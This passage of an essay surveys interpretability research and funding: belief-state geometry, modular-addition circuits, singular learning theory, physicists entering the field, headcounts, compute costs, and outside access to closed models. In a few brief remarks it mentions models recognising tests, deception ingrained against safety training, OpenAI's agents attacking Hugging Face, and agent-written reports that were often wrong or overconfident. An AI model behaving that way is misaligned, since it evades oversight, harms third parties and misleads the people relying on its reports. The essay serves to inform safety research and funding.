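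A simplified process shows how the probabilities change. Suppose each state prints its own letter 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two letters 10 per cent of the time. After printing, the process stays in the same state 90 per cent of the time and moves to each of the others 5 per cent of the time. An ideal observer would have these beliefs:

| Letters so far | State 1 (mostly A) | State 2 (mostly B) | State 3 (mostly C) |
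|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 73.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| A, B | 36.9% | 52.2% | 10.9% |
| A, B, B | 11.7% | 81.3% | 7.0% |

The general rule is

new belief = *ηT*(*x*) / (sum of the entries of *ηT*(*x*))

where *η* is the current row of probabilities and *x* is the letter that has just appeared. *T*(*x*) is a table giving the probability of printing *x* while moving from each state to each other state.

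A point in a triangle can represent any three probabilities that add up to 1, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and each later letter does the same to the previous copy. For Mess3, the points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller and smaller versions of itself.

The transformer's last layer has 64 activations for each letter. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe, *b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*, where *a* is the 64 activations and *b* is the belief the theory gives for the same letters. Together, *W* and *c* contain 195 adjustable numbers. When they plotted the probe's outputs, they got the fractal.

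A probe with 195 adjustable numbers might produce a fractal from almost anything. To check this, Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs, no longer matching them to the letters, and the probe's outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle. They also fitted a probe to 20 per cent of the data, and it still produced the fractal from the other 80 per cent. The pattern emerged gradually as the network trained.

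Another worry is that the fractal might reflect only the network's predictions, since the next-letter probabilities in Mess3 are enough to work out the belief. To check this, the researchers trained a transformer on a second process, which generates two random digits, each 0 or 1, and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. This process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit.

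The researchers compared distances between the network's representations of these beliefs with the distances the theory predicted. They measured the match with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than always guessing the average. R² was 0.95 for beliefs and only 0.31 for next-digit predictions, so the network was retaining information it would use only for later predictions.

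The prediction could easily have failed. Someone has since hand-built a transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs in a form a linear probe can read.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network used the beliefs. They also worked with only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Natural language would need far more hidden states than a model has activations for each word, so a language model could hold only a compressed version of the pattern. The theory does not yet predict what would be left out.

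### The same prediction in language models

Two years later, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction on six language models that anyone can download, the largest with about nine billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 20,000 letters generated by a hidden process, with no instructions. They used 40 versions of four processes, and invented three of the four processes so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

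In the best layer for each combination of model and process, linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief in the activations for the last ten letters with a different one, the model's prediction for the next letter shifted to match. Inserting a random belief did not move the prediction towards the same target, so the effect depended on which belief they inserted.

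This is much better evidence that a model uses its beliefs. But a belief includes the probabilities for the next letter, and the intervention might have worked by changing only those probabilities. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well. Even so, the model they studied most closely typically predicted about as well as a simple method that uses only the last three to five letters.

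*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used data closer to language than long strings of F, Q and V. Jerpelea had one language model write ordinary-looking documents while pushing it towards one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder features. The feature in use was the hidden state. At each word or word-piece, it stayed the same 95 per cent of the time and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight.

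A probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49 from a new 110-million-parameter model trained on these documents. A control model, trained on text in which the hidden state jumped at random, scored 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognising the features. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to the new model having learned how the hidden state moves.

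The result for the ring is stronger. The new model's average activations for the eight states formed a circle, and the true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders around it. In the control model, the true order did no better than most others. This is a striking success for a theory from outside computer science, although none of these hidden states is one a developer would worry about, such as whether a model is treating a conversation as a test.

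### Two ways to add on a clock

Max Tegmark's group at MIT drew more on physicists' methods than on any one theory from physics. In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Ziming Liu, Tegmark and others studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts getting new ones right. They made phase diagrams, which physicists use to show the temperatures and pressures at which a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Theirs showed which training settings made a network learn promptly, learn late, only memorise, or fail altogether.

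Zhong, Liu and colleagues took the same approach to modular addition in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Neel Nanda and others had found that a small transformer places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, which Zhong and colleagues called the Clock method. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. They add up to 390 degrees, the same position as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1.

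They argued that some networks used a different method, which they called Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so finding the line gives the answer. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross.

The researchers tested for this weakness by leaving one network with only one circle. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed completely for pairs at certain distances apart. A network can place its numbers on several circles in different orders, so that a pair opposite on one circle isn't opposite on another. With three circles, the network got 91.4 per cent right. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs from a single circle, compared with about 75 per cent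 for the Clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much each network could use attention. They found a sharp boundary between the two methods, like the line between ice and water on a phase diagram. Networks on both sides of the boundary got every sum right.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two methods. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that Clock and Pizza are both versions of a more general method, which combines several partial clues. For example, the remainders from dividing by 7 and by 13 together identify any whole number from 0 to 90.

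In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded two of the MIT group's networks, one labelled Clock and one Pizza, and found that the inputs to the neurons formed almost the same disc in both. They conclude that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They could check this only because the MIT group had published its networks. The dispute came two and a half years after the original paper and concerned tiny networks that do one kind of sum.

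In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock method in three language models with about six to eight billion parameters. They found that the models represent whole numbers below 100 on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10 resembles the one Levy and Geva used to read digits. Replacing a number's activations with values calculated from the helix restored the right answer almost as well as the real activations did.

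They could not find out how a model turns the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, which is the central step of the method. The helix also did worse than a generic summary of the activations on three of five other numerical tasks. Another group claims that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single method.

### Measuring how freely parameters can move

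Singular learning theory owes more to mathematics than to physics. Sumio Watanabe developed it using algebraic geometry, and the mathematician Daniel Murfet and the research organisation Timaeus apply it to neural networks. It measures how freely a network's parameters can change without making its predictions worse.

Suppose a network has one parameter, *w*, and its error is *w*². The values that keep the error below a small limit *ε* cover a range 2*ε*^(1/2) wide. If the error is *w*⁴, the range is 2*ε*^(1/4). Dividing the limit by 10,000 makes the first range 100 times narrower but the second only 10 times narrower. The exponent, here 1/2 or 1/4, is the local learning coefficient, *λ*. For a network with many parameters,

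volume of settings with error below *ε* ∝ *ε*^*λ*

approximately, when *ε* is small. If each of *d* parameters matters separately in the ordinary way, *λ* is *d*/2. But if two parameters affect the error only through their sum, as in (*u* + *v*)², *λ* is 1/2 instead of 1, because one can rise while the other falls.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a way to estimate this number for real networks, and researchers have used it to identify stages in the training of small transformers. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), one reason to study how abilities develop is to learn how deeply a capability such as deception becomes ingrained, and so how well it would resist safety training. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Murfet and others used a related measure to show that a 14-million-parameter model responds to hundreds of recognisable patterns, from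 basic syntax to the conventions of particular subjects.

Researchers have also applied these methods to models with up to nine billion parameters. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) object that nobody had compared the results at that size with a mechanism established by other means. They found that the usual way of estimating the coefficient moves each parameter by several times its own size. This changes the model's predictions, although the coefficient is supposed to describe changes that preserve them.

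They ran the missing comparison on Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, using the task of closing brackets in the right order. They first used interventions to identify a five-stage circuit, then measured how sensitive the predictions were to small changes in each of the model's 144 parts, at 154 points during training.

When this sensitivity changed, the part's effect on the task tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. But much of the correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so it is weak evidence about which parts perform the task. A measure closer to the learning coefficient was more specific to individual parts, but it didn't follow the growth of the circuit's parts once they had formed.

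In all three cases, people from physics or mathematics brought ideas that made definite predictions others could test. The results have been less useful for safety so far. For example, when Anthropic wanted to stop Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests, subtracting one average from another was enough.

### The routes physicists have taken

Shai worked at PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, which brings researchers from physics, biology and other sciences into AI safety. He also worked at Simplex, a research organisation he started with Paul Riechers, who co-wrote the 2024 paper. Riechers had published on computational mechanics in physics journals. Soon after the paper appeared, both organisations helped run a hackathon, a short research contest. It produced the hand-built transformer and a finding that another type of network represents the same beliefs.

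The 2026 follow-up has six authors. Three worked at Simplex and another was a trainee in the MATS programme. SPAR, which pairs newcomers with mentors, supported the project. The researchers thank the Astera Institute, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK's AI Security Institute, whose grant OpenAI funded. They do not give the amounts.

Within about two years, Shai and Riechers went from testing an imported theory to working on it with newcomers. This suggests that physicists can ease the shortage of supervisors if they arrive with their own research programme.

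Some physicists could work on interpretability without leaving their departments. A physics grant from the US National Science Foundation to the Institute for AI and Fundamental Interactions helped pay for both the Clock and Pizza paper and the helix paper. The Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation also funds university researchers who apply physics to learning in neural networks.

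Companies hire physicists too. Dario Amodei has a doctorate in physics, and his Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan was a physics professor. But a company may assign a physicist to making models more capable, which would add nothing to interpretability.

All these routes pay people before they have results, as grants do.

### Physicists whose problems AI can now solve

AI systems may be changing how many physicists want to move into interpretability. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test by Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru. Raju and a colleague collected 50 unpublished problems that would each take a leading physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve nearly 90 per cent of them. When the researchers gave it the official solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it identified subtle errors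 in those solutions. Its corrected score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than $3 per right answer.

In October another physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original work had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation.

A student planning a thesis of that kind might reasonably look for another field. Kagan-Kans reports that physicists are asking how to train the next generation. If enough students are reconsidering their field, funders could recruit some of them with an ordinary salary instead of a large prize.

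But the same tools give established physicists a reason to stay in physics. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin runs AI agents around the clock and has Astra check one of his old papers each day. Juan Maldacena, one of the field's leading figures, uses AI for some calculations and to search the literature. He says more and more physicists find it helpful for calculations that might once have been too long. Many physicists now do their research faster, but their enthusiasm for AI tools doesn't show that they want to study how the tools work.

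AI also reduces the value of some skills physicists would bring. An interpretability team doesn't need to recruit someone for a calculation that a model can do for $3. Raju thinks AI can now do nearly all the well-defined calculations people can set it, so what remains is open-ended research. Shai and colleagues' main contribution was to see that a theory of chaotic systems made a testable prediction about transformers. The young physicists Yudkowsky wants to attract have had less time to develop that kind of judgement.

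### What nobody has measured

These cases show that some physicists can do good interpretability research, but not how often they succeed, because they are among the best-known examples and physicists who tried the field and gave up are much harder to find. Plenty of good work also came from people who used no physics, including the discovery of the GPT-2 circuit that predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

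Nobody appears to have published a study comparing the output of physicists with that of recruits from computer science. A useful study would follow all the entrants from both backgrounds at several training programmes, including those who dropped out. After two years, reviewers who didn't know the entrants' backgrounds would judge their work. The study would also have to compare people with similar research experience, because a physicist with a doctorate might outperform a recent computer science graduate for reasons unrelated to physics.

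Even that study would provide little evidence about the people a billion dollars would attract. The physicists who have already moved into the field were interested enough to come for a salary or a grant. Those who would come only for a chance at $5 million may be more able or less interested in the subject, and a funder could find out only by offering the money.

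## Money, computing power and access to models

The effect of a billion dollars on interpretability would depend partly on how much money the field already has. Nobody publishes a total. The money comes from company budgets, venture capital, charities and governments, and much of it also pays for other research, so it is easier to start by counting people.

### How many people there are

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that about 0.1 per cent as many people worked on interpretability in early 2025 as on making AI more capable, but they gave no headcount to support this. A September 2025 survey of technical AI safety organisations includes headcounts and classes ten of the organisations as mainly doing interpretability.

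| Organisation | What it is | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI company | 40 |
| Goodfire | Interpretability company | 29 |
| Transluce | Independent laboratory | 15 |
| David Bau's group | University group (Northeastern) | 12 |
| Timaeus | Research organisation | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group | University group (MIT) | 5 |
| Tilde | Company | 5 |
| Guide Labs | Company | 4 |
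| Simplex | Research organisation | 2 |
| Decode Research | Runs Neuronpedia | 2 |
| **Total** | | **122** |

These figures are based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and the final numbers involve some guesswork. The survey put each organisation in one category, so it counts all 40 Anthropic staff it lists as interpretability researchers and none of the 30 it lists at Google DeepMind, where Neel Nanda's interpretability team works. It also misses most academics who study interpretability but don't belong to a safety organisation. The survey is therefore compatible with Robert Wiblin's description of a field with hundreds of researchers.

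If those 122 people were 0.1 per cent of the capabilities workforce, that workforce would total 122,000. That might be about right if the workforce includes the engineers who design chips and build data centres. If the workforce includes only the researchers who train the most advanced models, and there are 5,000 of them, interpretability has 2.4 per cent as many people. Yudkowsky and Soares could be about right, or off by a factor of 24, depending on whom they meant to include.

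Research papers suggest a share between those two. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model classed 657 of these papers, or 1.2 per cent, as safety research on interpretability, based on their titles and abstracts. But AI companies keep much of their capabilities work secret, so interpretability probably makes up a larger share of the papers than of the people.

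### Company teams and investors

AI companies don't publish what they spend on interpretability. Anthropic paid the researchers who competed with its agents at a rate equivalent to $300,000 a year. At that rate, the 122 people in the survey would cost about $37 million a year, not counting computing. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that interpretability funding is 0.01 per cent of capabilities funding. For $37 million to be that share, the world would have to spend $370 billion a year on capabilities.

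Goodfire, a company started in 2024, later raised four times that wage bill in a single round. It sells interpretability tools and uses them to improve its customers' models. In February 2026 it raised $150 million from investors including B Capital and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, as it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Torrence's Bloomberg report, *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, put its total funding at $209 million.

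The round valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, which is what investors thought the whole company was worth and not money it can spend on research. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, published in November 2026, gives a much larger sum, but if OpenAI had bought Goodfire, that money would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders. The purchase would have given some researchers a new employer without adding any to the field.

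OpenAI and Goodfire did not agree on a sale. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of the story, Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Anthropic already owned a small stake from a $1 million investment in 2025, its first direct investment in another startup.

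OpenAI's interest is evidence that AI companies will pay for interpretability, but it doesn't show which findings are right. In the talks, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Cammarata is the Goodfire researcher whose claim that most neurons have one main function is still disputed. A buyer can reasonably bet on a disputed idea because it profits if the idea proves useful and can afford the loss if it doesn't.

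Investors also want customers, and this affects which research Goodfire does. The company says it used interpretability to train a language model that makes up facts half as often. It also says it found a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers by studying the inside of a biology model with Prima Mente, a company that builds such models. Both claims come from a Goodfire fundraising announcement. If they hold up, they answer the complaint that nobody uses interpretability tools for anything practical.

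The first project also comes close to training a model directly on what interpretability tools reveal, which Dario Amodei warned against. Goodfire's customers want better models and may not mind if the tools stop working as an independent check, but someone hoping to catch a deceptive model should be more worried. Commercial money can therefore greatly expand the field without funding the checks that safety researchers want most.

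### Grants from charities and governments

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest charitable funder of this research. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it appears in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers at the three conferences. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants, appears in 10. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research, and several of the 21 subjects listed were kinds of interpretability.

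If one person's work costs $300,000 a year, a grant from Schmidt Sciences would pay for one to three years of it. The same grant would pay for much more work at a university, where a doctoral student costs a fraction of that. Academics also receive private money through the Simons Collaboration, and Martian's $1 million prize includes some grants.

Governments have given less money, usually for research broader than interpretability. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project opened in 2025 with £15 million from the government and its partners, and had about £27 million by early 2026, including money from OpenAI and Microsoft. The US National Science Foundation gave $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing service for studying large models.

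The Open Philanthropy call, the Alignment Project and the Fabric together come to about $85 million, a little more than half of what Goodfire raised in one round. The first two fund all kinds of alignment research, not only interpretability. This list leaves out many grants, including Coefficient Giving's grants outside that call, so the true total is higher. Still, these figures suggest that by 2026 investors had become at least as important to interpretability as charities and governments.

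### The Anthropic founders' pledges

Much more charitable money may be coming, because Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Each owns a little over 1.8 per cent of the company. In *The Anthropic IPO Is Coming. We Aren't Ready for It.*, Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta quote an estimate that the pledges are worth about $5.4 billion each and $37.8 billion together, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has given away in its history. Their essay is one of the Manifund Essay Prize winners described in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* (2026), published by the prize's organisers.

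Those figures assume that Anthropic is worth about $375 billion:

$5.4 billion / (0.018 × 0.8) = $375 billion

If the company's value halves, the pledges will be worth half as much. The founders also have to sell shares before they can give away cash, and they haven't promised any particular portion of the money to interpretability. But even one per cent of the $37.8 billion, spread over ten years, would be about $38 million a year, enough to pay all 122 people in the 2025 survey. Less than a fifth of one founder's pledge would cover Yudkowsky's $1 billion.

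Kim and Mehta ask whether anyone is ready to direct so much money. The organiser of the essay contest expects funding to "outpace opportunities" and thinks the field will need more people who work out what is worth funding. This fits what employers told MATS Research about a shortage of supervisors.

The conference papers are the strongest evidence that funders could find more to support. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in the first two of the three conferences in 2026. Of the 954 of these with full text available, only 150 showed a link to a well-known safety organisation or funder. Even allowing for some missed links, several hundred papers a year come from people the usual funders hardly reach. Many of these researchers already have supervisors and university posts, so a grant could pay for a student or more computing power without the need to train a new research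 group.

The extra papers might not be worth having. The researchers behind them passed peer review at a machine-learning conference, but passing doesn't show that a finding helps with safety. A funder would still need good judges, and at first there may be too few of them to spend the money well.

Money from Anthropic's founders would also create a conflict of interest. Much of the value of outside interpretability research comes from checking models that companies like Anthropic build, and researchers may hesitate to embarrass the people who pay their salaries. The founders could reduce this problem by giving the money to an independent body that chooses the grants.

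### What computing and storage cost

Some interpretability projects need very little computing power, while others need a lot. For example, in 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. DeepMind said that training them took more than 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 large language model.

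GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so Gemma Scope needed at least 6.3 × 10²². Suppose a rented chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. The job would then take

6.3 × 10²² / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 44,000 chip-hours

and cost about $88,000. A real project would probably cost several times as much, because some runs fail and chips spend time waiting for data. Even so, this is less than many people assume when they hear that a project used a fifth of GPT-3's computing.

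Storage may cost more than the chips. One layer of Gemma 2 9B produces 3,584 activations for each word-piece. At two bytes each, the activations for eight billion word-pieces take up 57 terabytes. DeepMind recorded three kinds of activation in each of the model's 42 layers, which would take up about 7 petabytes on the same assumptions. In all, it saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations. At a typical cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much for three months would cost $1.35 million.

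A researcher who wants to train only one autoencoder can avoid most of this storage by rerunning the model whenever training requires more activations. This uses extra computing power but costs less than storing all the activations. DeepMind stored its activations because it wanted to train hundreds of autoencoders on them.

Outside researchers can download the finished autoencoders without paying any of these costs themselves. A funder who pays once for a shared tool can save many small groups from doing the same work. The risk is that the tool turns out to be the wrong one. DeepMind's own team shifted its work away from sparse autoencoders less than a year after releasing Gemma Scope.

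Linear probes, which outperformed sparse autoencoders in that team's tests, are also far smaller. An autoencoder with 131,072 features for one layer of Gemma 2 9B has about 940 million parameters, while a probe on the same layer has 3,585. An ordinary laptop can train the probe in minutes once someone has recorded the activations. If simple methods continue to perform better, interpretability needs less computing power than its most famous projects suggest.

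Running the model being studied is a separate cost. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model from the 9.11 demonstration, takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one good graphics card. The largest Llama-3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and takes up 810 gigabytes, so a researcher needs at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it, and more to record its internal activations.

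The National Deep Inference Fabric, directed by David Bau, lets researchers run experiments on models hosted on shared computers. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, such as one that replaces certain activations in layer 10, and sends it to the computers, which already have the model loaded. The computers run the experiment and send back only the results. Many researchers can share one copy of a model this way.

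### Models that outsiders can't open

The Fabric can only run models whose parameters are public. Most of the models behind popular chatbots are closed, so outsiders can send them prompts and read the replies but can't see their activations. The one team that failed in Anthropic's blind audit had only that kind of access.

Open-weight models solve much of this problem for basic research. Researchers can use any of them to develop a method for explaining how a transformer adds numbers. Open-weight models are less useful for finding out whether a particular closed model is deceptive, because companies train their models differently and a finding about one may not hold for another.

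Most open-weight models also come without the kind of training data that the successful auditors could search, but some developers release everything. In September 2026 the nonprofit Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open data and training software to trace a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and then test fixes. Researchers outside the developer could not do this with a closed model, however well funded they were.

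In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo Research and METR (the last two study whether AI systems are dangerous) to let their staff examine its models from inside the company. OpenAI said the staff would see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

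Goodfire's researchers will watch OpenAI's models as they train and look for the causes of unwanted behaviour. According to IT之家, they will have access to internal signals from the training process. Interpretability researchers rarely get the chance to see how a problem develops in one of the most advanced models instead of searching for it afterwards.

Critics mostly object that the agreements give less than OpenAI promised. In September Altman pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that nobody could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;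 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

Goodfire's role drew particular criticism. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the details of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi wrote that this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he was glad OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability.

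Contract work seems a poor way to find out whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises, because the company is the customer. It can probably still be a good way to learn whether interpretability tools work on the newest models, since OpenAI gains from tools that find real problems. The larger difficulty for the field is that other researchers won't be able to repeat the work. If Goodfire reports that it found the cause of some strange behaviour in an unreleased model, outsiders can't run the intervention themselves.

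Researchers also have little time. Apollo's team of six has four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, spent only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the reports from the agents they used were often wrong or overconfident. More money for his group would not have made OpenAI extend the visit.

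### Losing people to capabilities work

Some alignment researchers worry that funding for interpretability will help capabilities research. Beginners who learn to study language models also learn to run experiments on them, write efficient code and manage large computing jobs, and AI companies pay very well for those skills. On this view, many young people choose interpretability over other alignment research because it prepares them for jobs at these companies. AI companies might also support interpretability training partly because they know how to judge the work and because some trainees may later help them build better products.

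Other researchers doubt that companies think this way. They find it implausible that Google DeepMind lets Nanda supervise outside trainees to recruit capabilities staff, though one thinks it plausible that Anthropic has such a motive when it hires juniors. People who already like machine learning may also choose interpretability because it suits them, rather than being led into engineering jobs by it, and some would have worked on capabilities if the field had not existed.

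The relative size of the two fields matters too. Suppose a funder trains ten people in interpretability and four of them leave for capabilities work. The six who stay make the interpretability field, which has 122 people, about 5 per cent larger. If capabilities work has 122,000 people, as the guess by Yudkowsky and Soares implies, the four who leave make it 0.003 per cent larger. Even if only 5,000 people matter to capabilities progress, the increase is 0.08 per cent. On these numbers, the main loss is that the funder paid for ten interpretability researchers and got six.

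This reply is weaker if the research makes AI more capable. Goodfire wants companies to give their models richer feedback during training about what to learn. If it succeeds, it could help the whole industry, not just the four companies that hired the trainees. A funder worried about this could pay for work with little commercial use, such as stricter tests of whether an explanation is right.

Companies can also draw people towards interpretability. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, used to lead a research team at Google DeepMind, and Cammarata once worked at OpenAI. But Goodfire says other staff left nonprofits or paused academic careers to join it. Some might otherwise have supervised students or published more of their results. In the 2025 survey, 78 of the 122 people worked for companies, and that share has probably grown since Goodfire raised its $150 million.

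Nobody seems to have measured how many people leave interpretability for capabilities work. Training programmes could find out at little expense by asking former trainees what they do now and what they would have done without the programme.

### Which barriers money removes

Funders can buy enough computing power for research on open-weight models. At the rough prices above, a billion dollars would pay for about 700 projects the size of Gemma Scope, far more than the field has ideas for. Spending a few million dollars a year on shared services and free tools would help more people than giving each group its own chips. Funders can also pay engineers and keep some researchers from leaving, although a charity would struggle to match the salaries at a leading AI company.

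Money does much less to give researchers access to closed models. OpenAI chose its four assessors and set the terms. A rich funder could pay the assessors' staff but could not make OpenAI give them more time or let other researchers in. A government could require wider access by law, or an AI company could choose to grant it at no cost.

Money also can't quickly produce experienced supervisors. It can't make an unreliable method reliable either, but it can fund the search for a better one.
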